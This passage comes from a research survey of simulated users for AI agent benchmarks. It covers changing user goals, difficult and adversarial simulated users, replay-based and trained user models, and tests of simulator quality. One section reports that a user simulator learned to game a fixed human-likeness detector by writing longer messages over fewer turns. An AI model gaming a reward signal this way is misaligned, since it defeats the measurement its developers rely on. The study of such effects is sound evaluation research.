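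The updated reference corrects this but gives the same score to the agents in the second and third rows. The agent in the second row ignored the new budget when booking. The agent in the third row made a booking that was correct at the time, then failed to respond. A check at turn five would have passed the agent in the third row.

If cancelling B costs $100, switching to C brings the total to $440, while keeping B costs $480. Neither fits the new budget, so replacing $500 with $350 in the reference isn't enough. The builder also has to decide whether this traveller would rather save $40 or arrive four hours sooner.

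### Changing the goal and keeping the answer

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, avoid writing new answers by building each conversation backwards. They take a problem from an existing benchmark and make it the user's final request. A language model, GPT 5.1, then invents what the user might have asked for earlier. Three kinds of step lead to the final request:

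- A **reveal** adds a detail, as when someone looking for a restaurant mentions being vegan.
- A **revision** replaces a detail, such as New York with Brooklyn.
- A **switch** moves from a related task to a new one, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

By the last turn, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the original tests can grade the agent's last answer. GPT 5.1 also checks that details invented for an earlier task don't change the answer to the final one. This method scores the last answer exactly but doesn't score the earlier turns. In the flight example, it would check only the traveller's final booking.

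The researchers tested nine models on 200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 web-research questions and 50 coding tasks. The full version has seven user messages and two steps of each kind. These are GPT 5.5's success rates:

| Conversation | Maths | Database | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
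| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Comparing any row with the first mixes the effect of the user's behaviour with that of a longer conversation. The reveals are a better baseline because the user's goal stays the same. Compared with them, revisions did no extra harm. GPT 5.5 scored higher with revisions than with reveals on all four kinds of task, though sometimes only slightly, and GPT 5.1 did at least as well with revisions on three of the four. Switches were harder on maths and database tasks. Most columns cover only 50 to 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

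Revisions may have been easy because the simulated user announces them. The default simulator builds its messages from templates, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and doesn't respond to what the agent says. A real user might just mention Brooklyn and expect the agent to notice the change.

Some of the largest drops seem to come from a limit on tool calls more than from changing goals. On the coding tasks, GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero when goals changed, Grok 4.20 from 84% to zero and Mistral Large 3 from 56% to zero. Tack and colleagues say that several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching code. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 200 calls because those models reached the limit more often. DeepSeek V3.2 then scored 76% with and without the changes.

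The researchers also tried restating the user's current request in full at every turn. On database tasks with switches, this raised GPT 5.5's success rate from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model got everything in one message. Much of the loss therefore came from difficulty in working out what the user now wanted.

An earlier benchmark, *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), changed the reference along with the goal. It gave each of 315 customer-service tasks an ordered list of goals, and the simulated user moved down the list during the conversation. It counted the turns until the agent acknowledged the new goal, used a relevant tool and achieved the goal. A shift counted as "recovered" if the agent acknowledged it and didn't transfer the customer to a person.

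An agent can acknowledge a new goal without achieving it. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% to 59.5%. These models are now old, but the mismatch is a good reason to report both recovery rates and task scores. Many of the goal sequences also look more like a series of tasks than a change of mind. In one example, a bank customer proves their identity, reviews some transactions and disputes one of them, without abandoning any earlier goal.

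### When following the user is a mistake

Sometimes an agent should question a new request. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) includes 490 scenarios in which a simulated user's requirements build up over several turns. In one, a beginner wants help with an Excel inventory tracker, then adds barcode scanning, a link to a payment system, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a timeline to build everything within a couple of months. To pass, the agent must say that this has become a major software project and reject the timeline. In the published example, the model recognised the complexity but supplied a plan anyway.

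Nine models passed an average of 92% of scenarios that tested whether they could keep track of several constraints, but only 24.6% of those with growing scope and 25.0% of those the benchmark calls "goal shift". In the goal-shift scenarios, the user starts asking about practical details before settling a larger decision, and the agent is supposed to return to that decision. An agent that follows the user's latest request fails here but can pass in the conversations of Tack and colleagues. We therefore can't conclude from the low pass rate that models are bad at noticing a new goal.

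The conversation itself seems to cause many of these failures. When Chen and colleagues put all the facts and the final question into a single prompt, the models passed many scenarios they had consistently failed before. One explanation is that agreeing to each small addition makes an agent less likely to reject the total.

The required answers are also open to dispute. The researchers wrote them as rules about what a good adviser should do, and no test can prove such a rule correct the way it can check a program. In a human audit of 100 scenarios, 87 were judged plausible, fairly graded and free of problems with the final challenge. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how often such conversations happen.

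TurnFlow's simulator identifies what the agent has just done, chooses a response by fixed rules and then has a language model write the message. On 200 matched cases, agents passed 36.5% with this simulator and 43.5% when templates delivered the information on a schedule instead. Templates like those of Tack and colleagues may therefore make a changing request easier to follow than it would be in a live conversation.

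### Difficult users with a fixed goal

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) changed the user's behaviour but kept the goal the same. They drew on marketing research and chat logs to create four difficult users. The first also asks for things the agent's tools can't do, such as booking a window seat when the train-booking tool has no seat option. The second digresses and complains if the agent ignores the digression. The third is impatient and may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and it stays cynical afterwards. The fourth sends very short or unfinished messages, such as "Book train, 2".

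Five agents each attempted 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 tasks based on MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about travel and restaurant bookings. They attempted each task four times with each user. These are the average success rates across the five agents:

| Simulated user | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Makes impossible requests | 54.1% | 26.7% |
| Digresses | 46.6% | 22.7% |
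| Impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 49.5% | 27.8% |

Digressions hurt performance the most on both benchmarks. The effects varied by agent. GPT-4.1-mini lost at most 4.5 points on MultiWOZ with any of these users, but combining digressions with incomplete messages cut its success rate from 92.7% to 76.1%.

Impatience looks fairly harmless in these results, but the main experiment may understate its effect because agents could not transfer a case to human staff. In an earlier test that allowed transfers, GPT-4.1-mini made them in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and 87 of 240 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed this option from the main experiment, along with eight tasks in which a transfer was the correct outcome.

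The impatient user also never leaves early. If it tries to end the conversation too soon, a second model cancels the ending, and the researchers rerun any conversation in which the user hasn't communicated the whole goal. This ensures that every task can be solved, but it also means that a slow agent isn't penalized unless it reaches the 30-step limit, even if the user threatens a boycott.

How users behave in training conversations also matters. After training on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative users, the small model Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users but only 61.2% of the time with users who made impossible requests. Training on the same number of conversations with a mixture of users raised the success rate for impossible requests to 85.7% without lowering the rate for cooperative users.

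In *ECom-Bench* (2025), a customer-support benchmark, Qwen-Max played a customer who was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, in all eight combinations. The vague customer still had a definite goal but expressed it poorly. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded 58.3% of the time with the calm, patient, clear customer and 40.0% of the time with the angry, impatient, vague one. Averaged over the other traits, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, impatience by 6 and anger by 2. The experiment used only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's manner strongly affected their results, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain and probably larger than on typical tasks.

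### Searching for the hardest user

Instead of choosing difficult behaviours in advance, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for ones that make a particular agent fail. Their simulator, StressSim, has a planner that decides what the user does next. For each task, a language model repeatedly rewrites the planner's instructions, and the search keeps the versions that score highest on

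$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1 - C)$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completes part *j* of the task, and *C* is 1 if the conversation is valid. In a valid conversation, the user communicates all the necessary information, stays consistent and keeps pursuing the original goal. The researchers set β to 5, so even the most damaging invalid conversation scores worse than any valid one. The search therefore can't improve its score by making the user ask for the wrong thing, as long as the language model that checks validity marks the conversation invalid.

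On 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 58.8% of the time with an ordinary simulator and 38.4% with StressSim. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 48.0% to 33.2%. The 69% drop that the paper emphasises for Gemini is in a different measure, the chance of succeeding four times in a row, which fell from 32.0% to 10.0%. Both agents ran with low reasoning effort.

The most common tactic was to withhold a detail or a second choice until a particular stage of the conversation. It appeared in 48% of the planner instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% for τ-bench. None of the eight groups of tactics was defined by anger. In some planner instructions, the user changed or withheld consent just before the agent acted. This comes close to shifting intent, although the underlying goal stays fixed.

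These tactics carried over only partly from one agent to another. Users designed to defeat GPT-5.4 nano also lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate, from 58.8% to 45.6%, though not as far as users designed to defeat Gemini itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, did as well with the users designed to defeat those two models as with the ordinary one, at 48.8% and 52.4%. StressSim is therefore useful for finding an agent's weaknesses but less suitable for ranking agents, because each one faces a different user.

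### Users who never decide

Most of these methods leave out users who stay vague throughout. Shim and colleagues reject any conversation in which the user doesn't communicate everything the agent needs, as do Sharma and colleagues. Tack and colleagues reveal every detail by the final turn, and the user in *SWE-INTERACT* eventually reveals the whole task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-Together works best with clearly defined goals and covers few ambiguous, open-ended tasks.

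Real users, such as those who make vague requests in SWE-chat, don't always specify everything they want. If the Lisbon traveller never mentioned a budget, any of the three flights might be acceptable, but a benchmark whose reference lists only one correct booking would fail agents that reasonably chose another.

A builder could accept several results and forbid certain actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket without asking. TurnFlow's lists of required and forbidden elements could support this grading, although its simulated users state their constraints. But a longer list of acceptable results makes the test easier to pass by luck. If all three flights are acceptable, an agent that picks one at random gets full marks, so the builder would also have to score whether the agent explained its choice or asked a useful question.

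### Is scripted difficulty any more realistic?

A simulated user who loses patience on cue may be as artificial as one who never does. These experiments certainly use unusual rates of such behavior. Tack and colleagues' full conversations contain two revisions and two switches, while SWE-chat attributes only about 7% of coding sessions to mind changers. Shim and colleagues' digressing user digresses in every conversation by design. In Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench study, only 1.3% of people's messages were emotional, though those participants had no money at stake.

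Human checks of these simulators mostly test whether the conversations look plausible. Nine annotators compared Shim and colleagues' simulated users with ones given only a prompt describing the behaviour, and preferred Shim and colleagues' about 70% of the time. Three annotators gave 40 TurnFlow conversations an average of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. For StressSim, two people applied the validity rules to 100 conversations and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, though one often disagreed with it about whether the user had communicated all the necessary information. These checks can catch absurd behaviour, but they don't compare the simulated users with real people on the same tasks. Tack and colleagues used GPT 5.1 to check their material, and say the material's wording may be more uniform than that of real users.

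*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) directly compares simulated users with real people in situations where the user's goals partly conflict with the AI's. The researchers ran 2,000 simulated conversations, varying how agreeable and extraverted the users were and how transparent and adaptable the AI was. People then talked to AI agents with identical settings. The simulations represented personality types fairly well but may have missed how strongly people react to the AI behaviour they can see. That would be a particular problem for simulating impatience, because a user's patience depends partly on how the agent treats them.

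It is easier to correct for simulated users who change their minds at an unrealistic rate than for ones who react unrealistically. If a simulator accurately reproduces what happens when a user changes their mind, researchers can weight that result by how often real users do so. For example, GPT 5.5 lost 9 points on database tasks in the full version of the changing conversations. If 7% of users behaved that way and the rest gave complete requests, its average would fall by only about 0.6 points. Weighting cannot correct the result if the simulated user calmly repeats its new request when a real user would have left.

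## Can a simulated user be both lifelike and repeatable?

Ideally, a simulated user would lose patience when a real person would, yet still bring the same task to every agent. Prompting for this hasn't worked well. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to play a more realistic customer, the agent's results with it moved further from its results with people. Researchers have also tried replaying recorded sessions, copying the habits of real users, training models to play the user, and combining language models with fixed rules.

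### Replaying recorded sessions

In Wu and colleagues' SWE-Together, only the timing of the recorded user's requests can change. After each agent turn, the simulator receives an analysis of the recorded session, a summary of what the agent just did, and a list of its own earlier decisions. The analysis is the same for every agent.

Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and had to pick the real one. They mistook the simulator for the real user in 46% of 312 judgments. The 95% interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good result, but the simulator's prompt contains the person's later messages word for word, so it could borrow human wording.

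The simulator also behaved consistently across agents. Wu and colleagues scored how fully it repeated the original requests and how well it stayed within them. It scored between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of the seven agents and 0.68 with the seventh. With every agent, though, it left out more than a quarter of the original requests, weighted by importance. Some of these may have been unnecessary because the agent had already done the work.

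The main weakness appears when a new agent departs from the record and no recorded message fits. *SWE-WhatIf* found that in such cases SWE-Together's simulator usually accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

SWE-WhatIf stores the user's reasons instead of a script. Language models extract from each recording what the user wanted, the criteria for accepting the work, and the conditions that led the user to raise or drop a request. A request to fix a failing test, for example, stays blocked until a test fails. After each agent turn, a model checks the work against these criteria and conditions, and the simulator updates the status of every request. A model then chooses what to raise and writes a new message in the recorded user's style. The goals and reasons stay fixed, while the wording, timing and choice of requests can change.

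The researchers replayed 89 sessions with both designs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for four kinds of fault. These are the shares of replays with at least one fault of each kind:

| Fault in the simulated user | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Leaves out a request that still applies | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| Asks for work the real user never requested | 44.9% | 52.2% |
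| Asks for something too early | 12.9% | 33.1% |

The freer simulator missed fewer chances to object but made more requests that the real user never made or made only later. The comparison comes from SWE-WhatIf's own developers, who also had to generate SWE-Together-style prompts for 24 of the 89 sessions.

A second test checked whether the simulated user could tell a better agent from a worse one. The researchers instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the recorded user had objected to and another to avoid them. They scored each replay as

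$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

where *s* is the share of goals met, and the two *n* terms count the follow-up messages from the real and simulated users. If the real user sent five follow-ups and the simulated one needed only two, the score doubles. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest, for a win rate of 66.3%. With SWE-Together, its win rate was 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

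Sixteen developers also supplied their own sessions and read replays of them with other agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulator kept insisting on something they would have let go. The developers' judgments are useful because they knew what they had wanted, though they can't be certain how they would have reacted to an agent they never used.

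The researchers then ranked five agents on 58 tasks. Their ranking was closer than SWE-Together's to that of Agent Arena, which is based on real users' coding sessions (Kendall's tau of 0.80 versus 0.60). Five agents make only ten pairs, so their ranking differed from Agent Arena's on one pair and SWE-Together's differed on two. That gap is too small to show which simulator ranks agents better.

SWE-WhatIf still depends on what happened in the recording. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the recorded user never reacted to comments, the simulated user ignores them. The simulated user also never makes new requests that the agent's different approach might have prompted.

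### Copying the habits of real users

A benchmark can keep its own tasks and scenarios, which determine what the simulated user says, and imitate real people only in how they write. For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Huang used to study pushback. GPT-4o turned each person's messages into up to 15 instructions, most with quoted examples. One profile includes an instruction to use "hmm" when hesitating, with a quote of the person doing so.

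To test the profiles, the researchers recreated 600 WildChat conversations, first removing any examples taken from the conversation being recreated. GPT-4o then compared each simulated conversation with the real one on five aspects of behaviour. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one. One of the five aspects, technical knowledge, already matched 93% of the time. For the other four, which included writing style and pace, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement that still left two-thirds of those comparisons failing.

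The researchers then gave randomly chosen profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and each of six models playing the customer in turn. The agent's average success rate fell from 48.3% with customers who had only the task to 45.1% with profiles on airline tasks, and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. These average drops of about three points could easily be chance, because the effects for individual models ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, though Zhu and colleagues present this as a realistic stress test. The largest loss came with gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers say ignores system messages, so the profiles are unlikely to have caused it.

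Some failures came from profiles that interfered with the task. In one airline task, the customer should have named two reservations to cancel. A customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another, the customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel the first time. The agent in the first task could have asked which reservations the customer meant, but in the second task the customer broke its instructions. Writing style and content are hard to separate because one way to write briefly is to leave out details.

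Zhu and colleagues also found that models exaggerate written descriptions of behaviour. When the prompt described the user as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's original behavioural instructions and 514 without them. The same personality prompt can therefore produce very different users when the model changes.

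Removing those instructions raised the average success rate on retail tasks by seven points. The researchers say the instructions had made the tasks artificially difficult, but exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because success rose most, by 16.7 points, when GPT-4o played the customer, and its messages were the least exaggerated. A language model had separated the behavioural instructions from the tasks, and it may have made some tasks easier.

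### Training a model to be a user

*Flipping the Dialogue* trained its UserLM models to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The models learned from 343,951 WildChat conversations, using the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. They also learned when users stop replying. The summary was deliberately vague because models given every detail tended to repeat it, while models given no goal were hard to direct towards a task.

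UserLM-8B varied the wording of its opening messages about as much as real users did, scoring 94.6% on a measure of this variety, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers also found that training worked better starting from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, than from a model already trained as an assistant.

When UserLM-8B replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The paper treats the lower figure as more realistic. Some of the drop may instead come from the simulated user leaving out information, since trained user models followed their instructions poorly on τ-bench.

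*MIMESIS* adds two stages to this kind of training. After learning from 21.2 million examples of human messages, its models learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want, to teach 13 patterns. These included judging work by an unstated standard and adding requirements after the agent had made progress. The reward for these patterns was

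$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where *e* measures whether the behaviour appeared, *p* whether it came at a suitable moment, *n* how natural it seemed and *c* whether the user stayed consistent with the task. Consistency has the smallest weight. A user who did perfectly on everything else and contradicted the task completely would still earn 0.9 out of 1, though other parts of the training had their own rewards.

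*MIMESIS* reports that on τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people as users and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models as users. With models trained to play users, including those from other teams, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap between people and the commercial models comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and the trained users' closer match may be partly a coincidence.

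### Rewarding both aims at once

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) address the trade-off most directly in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. To build UserLM-2.0, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real users' messages, as UserLM's developers had. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for staying on task and sounding natural in the same conversation.

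The coverage reward is the share of the task's details that the simulated user mentions. A language model checks the simulated user's messages against a full list of details. The simulated user sees only a more abstract version of that list, so it can't get a full score by paraphrasing its instructions.

The naturalness reward comes from a small detector trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. The reward is 1 if the detector gives the messages more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. When the detector was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

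The full reward is

$$r = q\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{ending}})$$

where *q* is 0 if the user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. The ending term rewards the user for stopping after it has mentioned every detail and penalises it for stopping sooner.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the details and convinces at least one of three detectors that the user is human. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. The best simulator from earlier research managed 14.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a user, managed 6.7%. The researchers also trained versions without some of the rewards:

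| Simulated user | Details covered | Ended the conversation | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on real messages | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Without the naturalness reward | 90.4% | 56.2% | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Without the coverage and ending rewards | 89.8% | 30.3% | 81.2% | 19.0% |
| With all the rewards | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

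The trade-off remains but is fairly small. Adding the naturalness reward lowered coverage by 2.4 points and raised the share of conversations that passed as human by almost 30 points. Adding the coverage and ending rewards lowered that share by about nine points, but many more conversations ended properly. Coverage stayed high even without its own reward, probably because the detector had access to the task during training and learned that real users usually mention everything in it.

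The test for passing as human is lenient because a simulator has to fool only one of three detectors. Compared with the version trained only on real messages, UserLM-2.0 did better against Pangram, a commercial detector, but worse against the other two. A detector trained on each simulator's conversations gave the earlier version an average 25.3% chance of being real and UserLM-2.0 only 9.4%. So reinforcement learning made the simulator somewhat less natural, even though the overall pass rate rose.

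Complicated tasks are also much harder for the simulator. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time when the task had one detail and 13% when it had seven, compared with 88% and 82% for real users. All of these were ordinary chatbot conversations with one assistant model, so the results may not carry over to customers who change orders or developers who inspect code.

### Mixing rules with a language model

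Another option is to make some of the user's behaviour completely predictable. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, combine a language model with a rule-based user that always gives the same reply in the same situation:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{rules}} & \text{with probability } \epsilon \\ u_{\text{model}} & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \end{cases}$$

The rules control which facts the user reveals and when. A rule might let the user give a delivery date only after the agent asks for it. The language model supplies more varied replies. During training, a separate coding agent reads the conversations and can change the rules or the value of ε.

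The researchers trained agents with each kind of user and tested them on ColBench, where agents have to draw hidden information out of a user. The average pass scores, with standard deviations over three tests, were 0.284 ± 0.046 after training with the language model, 0.229 ± 0.004 with the rules and 0.294 ± 0.019 with an equal mixture. The mixture's advantage over the language model is well within the variation between tests.

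These results also give little evidence about using such a mixture in a benchmark, because Cai and colleagues used it only for training, tested every agent with the same language-model user and didn't measure how lifelike the mixture was. A mixed user could also switch between two quite different ways of talking. It seems better to determine the content with rules and generate the wording with a language model, as AppWorld-UL does with its stored answers.

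### Does realism pay off?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. For one copy, the simulated user was a larger Qwen model prompted to act like a user, and for another it was the same larger model after it had been trained on WildChat users' messages.

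They then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns, picked the better reply each time and continued from it. The assistant that had practised with the prompted user won only 50.6% of comparisons with the original model, so people showed no detectable preference for it. The one that had practised with the trained user won 58.1% against the original model and 57.3% against the other practised assistant.

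This is the best evidence that realistic users are useful, because people judged the final assistants and the rest of the training stayed the same. But it covers only writing tasks. On WildBench, a set of real requests to chatbots, the trained user's advantage was largest for creative writing and not statistically significant for maths or coding.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted user. Giving it real opening messages and varied personas produced better assistants on WildBench, but the assistant that had practised with the trained user still won 58.5% of comparisons with the best of them. Using larger models for the prompted user brought no significant gain. An assistant that practised with a trained user of 32 billion parameters beat one that practised with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. WildBench's requests come from WildChat, which may have favoured users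 trained on that collection, but the study with people had a similar result.

A simulator that is good for training can be a poor choice for a benchmark. Gul and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter trained user from this study and found that it conveyed only 60.7% of the task details. Missing details matter less in training, where an assistant learns from many conversations and may benefit from practice with vague users. In a benchmark, they can unfairly cause an agent to fail.

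*MIMESIS* reports a similar training benefit, but measured it with nine user models instead of people. Two of the agent versions it ranked differed only in the simulated user they trained with. The one trained with the MIMESIS simulator beat the one trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine user models.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Much of the conflict between the two aims seems to come from prompting assistants to play users. Prompted this way, GPT-5.6 Sol passed as human in only 10.2% of conversations. UserLM-2.0, which is built on a small and fairly old model, passed in 71.8% and also conveyed more of the task. If the two aims were fundamentally opposed, one simulator shouldn't beat the other so clearly on both.

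Some conflict between being lifelike and being repeatable will probably remain. Real users in Gul and colleagues' comparison covered 96% of the details while sounding human, but the researchers had extracted those details from the same conversations, so the users could hardly have missed many. People do less well when they follow somebody else's instructions, as the failed human conversations in *Lost in Simulation* showed. A simulated user that never makes such mistakes is therefore less lifelike.

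It is easier to make a simulated user both lifelike and repeatable if only the average score has to be repeatable, rather than every message. A builder can fix the goal and the facts, then choose the user's behaviour at random from a set based on real people. One customer returning a lamp might be terse and another chatty, but both would want the same refund.

Drawing the type of user at random for each task adds very little noise. Suppose an agent succeeds with 70% of terse users and 50% of chatty ones. On a benchmark of 165 tasks split evenly between the two types, the standard error of its success rate is about 3.7 points. Drawing the type at random raises that to about 3.8 points. The builder can remove this difference by storing the draws and giving every agent the same sequence. Varying the user also makes a ranking depend less on how well each agent suits one particular user.

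RealUserSim comes close to this design, since it assigns real people's profiles at random to fixed tasks. Its terse airline customer shows why the goal needs protection, so the simulator should be free to leave out a detail at first but should have to provide it when the agent asks. The builder also needs to know how common each kind of behaviour is among the people the agent will serve. WildChat's users were writing to a chatbot and may not behave like airline customers.

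This design still leaves out customers who change their goal. A customer who leaves before giving the order number may make it impossible for any agent to succeed.

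## How can a benchmark builder test a simulator?

A builder can test a simulated user with existing measures such as the User-Sim Index, which compares simulated customers with human ones, and UserProxyBench's adherence score. A quality measure is useful only if it falls when the simulator gets worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately damaging a simulator.

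### Ten kinds of damage

The researchers started from recordings of people working with agents on web apps, games, documents and similar products. For each recording, a model wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements and style. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, once normally and once with a flaw added. Both replays used the same opening request, files and agent, so a good measure should score the flawed one lower.

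They tested measures adapted from three earlier projects: SWE-Together, the simulation toolkit VISTA, and *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). They counted a project's measures as detecting the damage if at least one fell by more than chance would explain.

| Damage | What the simulated user does | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Pursues a plausible but different result | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
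| Dropped constraints | Forgets firm requirements after the opening | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| Changed style | Writes formally instead of tersely, for example | VISTA |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening | SWE-Together |
| Too much help | Diagnoses bugs and proposes fixes | None |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results despite errors | VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Early stopping | Stops after about half the real user's turns | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
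| Front-loading | States every requirement in two messages | None |
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes | All three |
| Lasting grudge | Stays dissatisfied whatever the new agent does | None |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six kinds of damage, and VISTA detected five. All three missed favouritism, which is especially serious for a benchmark because it can change the ranking while each conversation looks normal.

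Even an undamaged simulator can treat unequal work as equal. One real user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. In the replays, one agent made image files for the logo and banner, while another only supplied prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both agents' work "perfect".

When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues combined each project's measures into one score, a user who approved broken work tended to score higher than the undamaged user. The undamaged user scored higher in only 34% of pairs with SimulatorArena's measures, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's, counting ties as half. A user who approves everything rarely complains, and some of these measures reward smooth conversations. The way the measures were combined is partly to blame. For example, the combined score included SimulatorArena's ratings of the assistant, which were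 not meant to judge the user.

Human readers didn't do much better. When shown pairs of replays, they picked the damaged one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half correct. They scored 66% on approval of broken work and 50%, chance level, on front-loading.

### Three levels of measurement

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own measures, which work at three levels.

**Agreement on agent rankings.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the simulated user's reactions, and each agent gets a satisfaction score:

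$$\frac{N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Each *N* counts reactions of one kind, and the total includes the end of each session. The researchers rank the agents by this score and use Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with a reference ranking. One weakness is that the formula counts stopping as a good sign, though some users stop because they have given up.

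**Population-level fidelity.** This level compares simulated users with real ones as groups. It covers the kinds of message they send, basic statistics such as message length, how much of the information comes from the user, and how users react to errors. The last of these uses the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{negative reply} \mid \text{no error})$$

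and a score of $100\,(1 - |\Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|/2)$. This scale is generous. Suppose real users reply negatively after 60% of errors and 30% of the time otherwise, while simulated users do so 80% and 70% of the time. The simulated users' complaints barely depend on the agent's errors, yet the score is still 90.

**Fidelity to the individual user.** Language models check whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and persona. In one case, the real user built a YouTube channel about alternate history, while the simulated user built one about internet mysteries. The replay got full marks on VISTA's goal measure and SWE-Together's intent measure, but was rated a major change of goal on the new measure. That rating is debatable because the real user had picked the topic from an agent's suggestions and might have chosen differently from another agent's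 list.

The new measures caught all ten kinds of damage, but the researchers chose the damage themselves and designed the measures after finding gaps in the older ones, so the result doesn't show how well the measures would catch an unexpected failure. The eight main measures are also more likely to produce a false alarm than VISTA's three. If each measure has an independent 2.5% chance of falsely registering a drop, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% for eight measures and 7% for three.

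Most of the drops were clear enough to make false alarms a minor concern, but the result for favouritism was close. Favouritism lowered Kendall's tau by 0.04 on the new measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's measure. The 0.03 drop counted as a miss because its confidence interval just reached zero.

Damage is also harder to detect when it affects only some conversations. The new ranking measure scored the unbiased set higher in 99% of comparisons when every replay with the favoured agent was biased, but in 55% when a tenth of those replays were. The measure of message types always scored the undamaged group better when every user in the other group approved broken work, but usually scored the damaged group better when half did. This may be because the normal simulator complained more than people do, so adding some undemanding users brought the average level of complaint closer to theirs.

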